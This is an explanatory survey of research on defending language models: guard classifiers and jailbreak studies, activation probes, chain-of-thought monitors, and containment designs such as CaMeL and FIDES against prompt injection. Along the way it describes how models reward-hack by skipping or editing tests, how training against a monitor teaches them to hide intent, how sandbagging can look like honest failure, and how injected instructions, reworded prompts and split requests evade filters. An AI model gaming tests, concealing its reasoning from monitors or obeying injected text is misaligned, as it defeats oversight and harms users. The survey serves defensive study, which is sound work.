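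But the classifiers' errors may not be independent. A farmer's question about storing pesticides might trigger both classifiers for the same reason. If the second classifier keeps 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, 2,000 remain and only about 4 per cent of the flags are real. If it repeats all of the first classifier's false alarms, it doesn't improve the share of flags that are real. Agreement about harmful requests helps in this arrangement, because the system keeps all 95 real flags if the second classifier flags everything harmful that the first one did.

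Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes a probe a useful partner for a classifier. However, they measured this correlation on jailbreak attempts, and the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes about harmless requests.

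The final system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe flags, so the second stage clears most of them. But if one request in 100,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in 50 would be justified. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is that one user in 2,000 has to rephrase a question, but a refusal would be a poor basis for closing someone's account.

### A single forbidden topic

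Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects, which should make their task easier. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the task would become solvable if the only goal was to stop models from helping anyone make a bomb. An attack counted as successful only if the answer went well beyond Wikipedia and would let a middle-school pupil build a lethal device. The researchers judged the answers themselves, because a developer could use any automated judge as the filter and get a perfect score from that judge.

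Wang and colleagues tested seven commercial models, three versions of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to refuse 3,725 known attacks, and five existing classifiers. Each defence failed against at least one kind of attack. The three trained versions withstood all 321 old jailbreaks about bombs, but a manually written request about a less familiar type of bomb still succeeded 10 to 60 per cent of the time. The best existing classifier, which used GPT-4o, withstood that request but failed completely when the text it was judging contained instructions addressed to it. Wang and colleagues thought GPT-4o's greater ability explained both results.

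They then built their own classifier, which read the whole conversation and worked through a checklist. Members of the public found six workable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and the team used these attacks to improve the classifier. The new classifier did better than the others in most tests, but one of the 321 old jailbreaks consistently got past it.

Wang and colleagues scored classifiers strictly, by the share of harmless requests each would have to refuse to stop every successful jailbreak, and counted anything over 5 per cent as a failure. Their own classifier missed one old jailbreak and, because it had no adjustable threshold, could stop it only by refusing everything. It therefore scored 100 per cent, the worst possible result. A narrow topic did not make perfect protection possible, but the experiment gives little evidence about how rare failures could become. The five existing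 classifiers were also general-purpose tools, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that further training on the topic would have improved them.

### Updating the guard after an attack

If some new attacks will always get through, a company can try to make each one work only briefly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach with six jailbreak strategies against three models. For each strategy, a language model took one successful example and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful goals. The team then fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and on harmless requests.

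The success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent for modified versions, while refusals of harmless requests rose only minimally. Without the imitations, the updated guard still let through about 12 per cent of attacks, compared with 1.3 per cent when it had all of them. The team also tried filters that matched patterns in the text, which worked well against the original strategies but much less well against modified ones.

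The method depends on noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise harmful replies after sending them, but doing so is of little use if a single reply can cause a disaster. The method suits cases where an attacker needs many answers over a long period. The researchers also chose the modified attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the updated guard.

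Piet and colleagues tested regular updates to a detector on a more realistic sequence of attacks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5 per cent. Weekly retraining reduced the average miss rate from 4 to 0.3 per cent, with false alarms on 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. After the first month, the retraining used the detector's own classifications instead of new human labels.

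This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If such a detector mistakes a completely new kind of attack for a harmless request, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second tool that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, adds it to other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers them. With false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests, this tool missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 per cent for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector missed. The people who wrote the jailbreaks in the main dataset were not trying to evade either tool.

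Other researchers have since automated more of the process. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard needed between 2 and 38 updates, with a median of 2, to reach its best performance against each new wave of jailbreaks. The guard in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continuously against a program that develops new attacks. It caught an average of 95.0 per cent of unsafe content across nine tests, a figure that does not include false refusals.

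### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten classifiers from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others that companies can download instead of building their own. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3 per cent of prompts correctly, and the worst 38.0 per cent. The Llama Guard models passed 97 to 99 per cent of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8 per cent of harmful ones.

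Young also wrote 145 new prompts, many of them disguised as business or research requests. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 33.8 per cent on these, compared with 91.0 per cent on prompts from public collections. Young suspects that the guard models were trained on the public prompts or similar ones. But the new prompts may have been harder. Nearly all of them were also harmful, while the public collections included harmless prompts, so a guard that flags too few prompts would score lower on the new set even if it had not been trained on the public ones. The paper also gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but its five sources add up to 1,545.

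IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between public and new prompts, at 6.5 percentage points. But it was also one of two guard models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. A company could prevent these answers from doing harm by using the guard's output only to block or pass requests, and never showing it to the user.

*CourtGuard* (2026) also found large differences between guard models. Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed most attacks from two adaptive methods, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B did far better. The paper proposes a rival system, so its comparison isn't independent, but both studies suggest that the choice of guard model matters. A company would learn more by testing candidates on new attacks relevant to its own product than by comparing published scores.

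### Harm that no single request reveals

Glukhov and colleagues described how a user can split a plan into innocent questions. If the user spreads those questions over twenty conversations, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't recognise the plan. An exchange classifier can detect it only if enough of the pieces appear together. Otherwise, a company would have to link the conversations, possibly across several accounts.

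Even a single question can be hard to classify. The most successful of Anthropic's human testers often replaced a dangerous question with a harmless-looking one on a related subject, or got the model to write so much that some useful details appeared. Sharma and colleagues believe the automated grader greatly overrated the usefulness of many of these answers because it had trouble telling general knowledge from practical instructions. Classifiers have the same difficulty, and one that blocks all the related general knowledge will also block questions from students and chemists.

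Sharma and colleagues argue that imperfect answers would still hinder someone attempting a long process. They imagine a novice who has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step with fully detailed instructions and a 50 per cent chance with half the detail. They assume, based on their most successful tester's results, that the guarded model gives full detail for 60 per cent of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 77 per cent. The chance of completing a 50-step process falls from about 8 per cent with full detail throughout to about two in a million with the guarded model.

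This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the novice gets only one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance of success would be about 88 per cent with an unguarded model and 0.5 per cent with a guarded one. Guarding the model would still reduce the chance considerably, but by a factor of less than 200 instead of more than 30,000. The team warns that real novices can recover from some errors and that its mathematical model is only an illustration.

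Prompt injection is difficult for a different reason, because the text may not concern a dangerous subject. A classifier trained to recognise text about chemical weapons would let through the hidden line about the plumbing firm's invoices. Catching that line would require information about who wrote the instruction and whether that person had the authority to give it.

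## Experiments on reading a model's activations and reasoning

A guard classifier checks the text that enters and leaves a model, but the company running the model can also examine the activations in between. If it is a reasoning model, the company can also read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Either might reveal a problem that isn't visible in the final answer. For example, if the plumbing firm's assistant is misled by the line hidden in the price list, its chain of thought might include "The supplier wants the last ten invoices, so I'll forward them."

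### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest kind of probe is linear. At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of activations, usually several thousand of them. The probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a layer had only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and the weights were 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the score would be 0.6 − 0.3 + 1.8, or 2.1. The basic version then averages the scores over the whole text:

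*s* = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, *w* is the list of weights, and *n* is the number of tokens. The system flags the text if *s* is above a chosen threshold.

Developers run labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. An optimisation program then adjusts the probe's weights until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones score low. The model doesn't change, and the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads.

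A linear probe can work only if a weighted sum of activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two activations have the same sign for every harmless request and opposite signs for every harmful one. Their signs then show which requests are harmful, but no weighted sum of the two can separate the groups. Some probes instead use a small neural network, which can learn such patterns. Any probe also depends on its training examples, because it may learn to detect something that merely accompanied harm in them.

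### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. These include requests for medical or investment advice, so a flag doesn't mean anyone did anything wrong. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the team removed those that a program could classify from telltale words such as "minor". The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The team tested the probes on six collections of other text, including medical notes and chatbot conversations.

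The best probes McKenzie and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned for the task, and needed roughly a million times less computation. But when the team set the threshold to flag only 1 per cent of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. The team concluded that neither should act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

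Some errors show what the probe had learned. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss requests phrased in ethical-sounding language, such as one to advocate "responsible money laundering". Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably.

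Deception is harder to detect, since a lie can look exactly like an honest mistake in text. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which found that probes could reliably detect deception across varied datasets. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that earlier probes for truthfulness failed simple tests on new kinds of statement. McKenzie and colleagues consider it an open question whether activations reveal dangers that text alone can't.

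### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful texts a probe catches against the share of harmless texts it flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

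The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. Suppose one harmless text in ten, perhaps everything written by security researchers, scores higher than any attack, and the other nine score lower than any attack. The AUROC is then 0.9. But if the company will accept false alarms on only 1 per cent of harmless texts, it must set the threshold so high that the probe catches no attacks.

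An average can also hide a new kind of attack. If 5 per cent of the harmful texts in a test score below every harmless text, and the rest score above them all, the AUROC is 0.95. An attacker who learns to write texts like those 5 per cent will evade detection every time.

### Gemini's probes on a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is hard for any classifier because defenders ask very similar questions. They trained the probes on short prompts, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of which were ordinary computer code.

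The basic linear probe missed 14 per cent of the short attacks and 99 per cent of the long ones. It missed more of the long ones because it averages the scores of all the tokens in the input. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 9, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 9, but with 900,000 tokens of code around it the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code without the request.

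Using the highest score of any single token avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the probe, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 per cent chance. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a design that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. The table compares it with the alternatives.

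| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe using highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

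The chosen design solved the problem of length but was still weak against reworded attacks. It also missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several messages. The team calls the reworded attacks "adaptive red teaming", but another Gemini model rewrote each request only once. An earlier version that gave this model feedback and let it try again was not significantly more successful. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

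Probes based on this work now run in Gemini. Like Anthropic's newest classifier system, they work better when combined with a language model. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8 per cent of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually an ordinary language model with instructions about what to look for, so it needs no labelled examples. It is useful only if the reasoning it reads reflects what the model is about to do. There is some reason to expect that it does. Models learn from human writing, in which people who write "This is hard, let me skip some of the tests" often go on to skip them. Writing out a plan also helps a model carry it out, so training that rewards good answers tends to preserve readable plans.

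Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), tested whether a monitor catches more reward hacking when it can read a model's chain of thought. They studied an advanced reasoning model that OpenAI was still training. The model had to write software that passed a set of tests, and it found two reward hacks that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the program skip tests. A monitor built from GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60 per cent of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought.

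The monitor also found task-specific hacks that nobody had listed for it in advance. The 95 per cent figure, however, applies only to the two widespread hacks. The team could measure performance on those because a simple text search found them afterwards, but nobody knows how many subtler hacks the monitor missed.

### How penalising bad thoughts can hide them

If a monitor can detect plans to cheat, developers might be tempted to penalise those plans during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model, on tasks where it could cheat by editing the tests. Before they added the penalty, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost all the cheating. They then rewarded the model only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing.

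Under this rule, an attempt gets no reward if the model openly plans to edit a test. An honest solution gets the reward, but so does an attempt in which the model edits the test after some harmless remarks about checking the code. Training makes both behaviours more likely because both are rewarded. When the model can't solve a problem honestly, it can get the reward only by cheating without revealing its plan.

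At first, the penalty led the model to produce more honest solutions. With more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but the monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, concludes that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and hides the intent. The developer is then worse off, because the monitor's results make the problem look solved. Adversarial training had a similar effect on some of the backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues studied, which stopped behaving badly in the tests but not elsewhere.

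Hiding was easy in this experiment because editing a test takes little planning and the monitor couldn't see the edits. More complicated cheating may require reasoning that the model has to write down. Baker and colleagues still advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model then performs slightly worse or costs more to run. They call this a "monitorability tax".

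The researchers also tried using the monitor without training against it. They discarded suspicious solutions and asked the model for new ones. Halfway through training, the model trained without a penalty often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Discarding solutions therefore blocks flagged cheating, but it can leave the user with no answer.

Weaker pressures might have the same effect as a direct penalty. A company may train a model to reason briefly because tokens cost money, or to keep its reasoning presentable because users will read it. Even fixing only the faulty tasks that a monitor flags could favour hacks the monitor misses, although Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this.

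### Measuring whether reasoning can be monitored

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a new opportunity that might not last, and discussed how training and new model designs would affect it. A model that passes numbers instead of words between reasoning steps would leave much less for a monitor to read.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on both measures when working on difficult tests. A good grade shows that a model's reasoning is normally readable, but the method does not test models that are trying to mislead a monitor.

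Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. They use three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers add something to a prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it changed the answer. In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must find evidence of one of them. In an outcome test, the monitor must predict something researchers can check, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task that was impossible to do honestly.

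The researchers score the monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour cases it flags by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the first group and clears 95 per cent of the second scores 0.855. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so they can compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

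OpenAI's team found in late 2025 that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. Longer chains of thought generally helped, and a monitor given access to only the reasoning did much better than one given only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced the average monitorability score, but scores fell on some tasks, where models could manage with less reasoning and began to write less of it.

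### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives the detailed results, calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial".

Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer chains. It remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In the health test, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

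Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, and a monitor can't read reasoning that isn't written. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint or opinion that had influenced them. In another, Astra was worse at concealing confidential figures it had been told to leak. Monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's do in practice, generally did worse.

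Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. Researchers test this by asking a model to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as writing only in lower case, while it solves a problem. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. An earlier OpenAI post on the subject was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI treats Astra's result as an early warning, because a model that can control how its reasoning looks might also be able to make it misleading.

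The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, so the penalty experiment doesn't explain the change. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that earlier coverage had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited how far it used the design. The system card says that design changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this doesn't rule out an effect on monitoring.

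OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This is encouraging, but the monitor would also raise fewer flags if Astra's misbehaviour were harder to recognise. OpenAI warns that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

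### What each method can see

A probe can respond to something the model never writes down, so it is an obvious candidate if chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI lists monitoring of activations among the alternatives it is investigating. But a probe detects only the kind of danger covered by its training examples, which somebody must choose and collect in advance, whereas Baker and colleagues' monitor found unfamiliar hacks from general instructions. A linear probe also produces only a score, without the sentences that a human reviewer can check in a chain of thought.

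The probe is far cheaper to run than the chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that has to process everything it monitors. Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a monitor as capable as the original model could double the cost of a service. Probes are therefore practical for screening all traffic, while chain-of-thought monitors are better suited to agents whose mistakes could be serious. OpenAI nevertheless monitors all of Astra's work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

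A probe tends to fail on inputs unlike its training examples, as happened with the long prompts, while a chain-of-thought monitor fails when the reasoning is missing, unreadable or misleading, even on a familiar task. Researchers have found ways past both kinds of monitor in adversarial tests.

Outsiders often can't read a model's activations or its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead. Customers who use a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so they must rely on the provider to run the probe and act on its flags.

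If chains of thought become uninformative, probes may not fully replace them. To train a probe to detect deliberate underperformance, a developer needs examples in which the model underperformed on purpose and others in which it tried and failed. The answers can look identical in both cases, and the chain of thought has been one of the few ways to tell them apart.

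## Experiments on limiting what a fooled model can do

Trained resistance, guard classifiers and probes all miss some attacks. Suppose they all miss the hidden line in the price list, and the plumbing firm's assistant writes a request to email the last ten invoices to a stranger. No invoice has been sent yet, because a language model only produces text. A separate program has to recognise the request as a tool call and carry it out. That program is ordinary code, so no wording in an email can make it break its rules. David C's advice to design for a model that will fall for injections relies on this. Researchers have tested how much such code can guarantee and how much less useful it makes an agent.

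### Permissions, sandboxes and labels

Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, doesn't need a tool for sending it. The principle is harder to apply than it sounds, because tools that are harmless on their own can do harm together. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tidies a user's files and can only search for them and move them. A hidden instruction could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

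A sandbox is an environment in which a program can use only the connections its owner has opened. If an agent writes code to analyse a company's sales, a sandbox can stop that code from altering the live database or contacting an unknown server. The sandbox can't stop the agent from putting confidential figures in the chart the user requested. Real sandboxes have also had security holes.

Permissions and sandboxes can allow or forbid sending mail, but they can't distinguish a message the owner wanted from one sent because of instructions in a stranger's email. Information-flow control can, because it attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data moves. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and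 Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Before each action, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two main rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data.
- Data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *S* is the set of people who may read it.

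This bookkeeping is harder with language models because it is hard to tell which parts of its input a model's reply depended on. It is safest to assume the reply depended on all of them. Once an assistant has read one untrusted email, then, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted too, and the first rule forbids it to act, even to answer the firm's mail.

### CaMeL and the document for Bob

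CaMeL avoids this problem by using one model to plan and another to read. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea that Willison had published in 2023. Suppose a user writes, "Read my email and send Bob the document he asked for." The planning model sees this request and a list of tools, and writes a short program:

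1. Fetch the latest email from Bob.
2. Ask the reading model which document Bob wants, and store the answer as *title*.
3. Fetch the document called *title*.
4. Send that document to Bob's address in the user's contacts.

The planning model has not received the email, and the plan doesn't change from this point. An interpreter, which contains no language model, runs the program line by line. In step 2 it gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return text. The planning model refers to the answer as *title* and never receives its contents.

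The interpreter also tracks the labels. The answer stored as *title* is untrusted because it comes from an email, and the document has its own list of permitted readers. Before step 4, the interpreter checks whether Bob is on that list. If he isn't, it blocks the message or asks the user.

Now suppose Bob's email includes a forwarded thread in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the last ten invoices to an outside address. The instruction can't cause the invoices to be sent, because the program has no step that sends them, the planning model never reads the instruction, and the reading model can't send anything.

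However, the line can change *title*. If the reading model returns "staff salaries", the interpreter fetches that file but doesn't send it unless Bob is one of its permitted readers. If the reading model returns the title of an old price list that Bob may read, the check passes and Bob gets the wrong document. The protection also depends on step 4 taking Bob's address from the contacts. If the planning model had taken it from the email, the attacker could have substituted his own address. Only the list of permitted readers would then have protected the document, and a public document has no such list.

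The guarantee assumes that the user and the planning model are trustworthy, the labels are correct and the interpreter has no bugs. CaMeL also makes the agent rigid. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the plan can't depend on what the agent learns from its tools. If Bob wants "the contract, or the draft if Carol hasn't signed yet", the program has no step for finding out whether Carol has signed.

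### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat CaMeL as an example of one of six design patterns. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the injection is in the results |
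| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | The content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles a reading model's answers without seeing them | The answers themselves |
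| Code, then execute | A planning model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action that the model chose before the deletion |

The strictest patterns suit narrow jobs. A shop's chatbot that only links to a customer's last order or the password page can use the action-selector pattern and lose very little usefulness. Map-reduce would suit an agent that looks through a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accountant. A poisoned file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it couldn't affect how the agent treated the other files.

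Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications in this way. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents with deliberately limited abilities. They assess the designs in their case studies by argument, and the measurements come from other work.

### AgentDojo and the first results

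Many of the measurements use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test on which Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed attacks. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. In one case, the user wants the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to his account. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

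Ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker succeeded. The team did not want a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) summarise CaMeL's results on AgentDojo as a near-zero attack success rate with high task completion. The usual AgentDojo attack is a fixed text, but rewording it could not add a step to CaMeL's program. Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that deterministic designs, which they say include CaMeL, reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

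### Microsoft's FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a more flexible system in which the planning model chooses one step at a time. The software hides untrusted results in named variables. The planning model can pass on a variable without seeing its contents or have a reading model process it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, which rules out many later actions.

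The reading model can also give a restricted answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planning model only needs a yes or no. An attacker can falsify that answer and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but he can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without these restricted answers. With the policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each setting.

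| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| All tasks | 82 | 41 | 52 |

The security result depends partly on how the team assigned labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The company could mark everything from outside as untrusted, but that would block more legitimate work. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks also succeeded against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted such cases because the software had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had changed only some text.

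The policy correctly blocked many of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of variables or made unnecessary tool calls. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

One success depended partly on luck. A user had asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious without opening its description, which an attacker might have written. Since this decision was based on trusted data, the policy allowed the change. The policy checks where the information behind a decision came from, but it doesn't check whether the decision was sensible.

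### Harm within the rules

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the account number have to come from that file. A policy that forbids payments based on untrusted data therefore blocks genuine bills, while an exception for bills lets a forged one pass every check. A firm can limit its losses with a maximum payment or a list of approved payees, but within those limits the software still can't tell a forged bill from a genuine one.

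False content is also difficult to contain. A poisoned price list might make the reading model understate a supplier's prices. The agent would follow its plan exactly, but the plumber would order from the wrong firm. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reading model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could also require the content of every message to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail.

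Information can also leak through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and sends a routine message only if the file mentions redundancies. The message passes the check because it contains no confidential data, but anyone who knows this rule can infer from its arrival that the file mentions redundancies. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. Closing it would essentially mean forbidding any visible action after the agent has read anything confidential.

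These designs do little to prevent jailbreaks, because they treat the user's instructions as trusted. The harm may also be entirely in the text of the answer, so there is no tool call to block.

### Asking the user for approval

Many agents already ask for approval before any action with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were therefore unfair to containment, because they compared a contained agent working alone with an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. Their own test counted the tasks an agent could complete without any action that needed approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks this way, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent. Labels help because the software has to ask only when it can't establish that an action complies with the policy.

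Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1 per cent. It builds on FIDES but tells the planning model the rules, so that the model can look for a plan that complies. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If a colleague's email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. With o4-mini, the approvals needed for all completed tasks fell from 36.8 under FIDES to 19.2, while task completion fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent.

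Containment can make an agent more useful under attack. In WASP, a test in which agents comment and vote on simulated websites, attacks diverted ordinary agents in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. With o3-mini on the Reddit site, PRUDENTIA completed 58 per cent of the users' tasks, while the ordinary agent, often confused by the injected text, completed 25 per cent. But the tasks were only to comment or vote, so the agent never had to base a decision on what strangers had written.

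The AgentDojo results hold only if a person would recognise and reject every malicious action, and the experiments didn't test this with real users. People who see frequent requests for approval start to approve them without thinking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking an email is much harder over a voice interface than on a screen, and that even a careful user won't notice data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. Approving a whole email saves time, but if it contains a hidden instruction, the software treats that instruction as trusted from then on.

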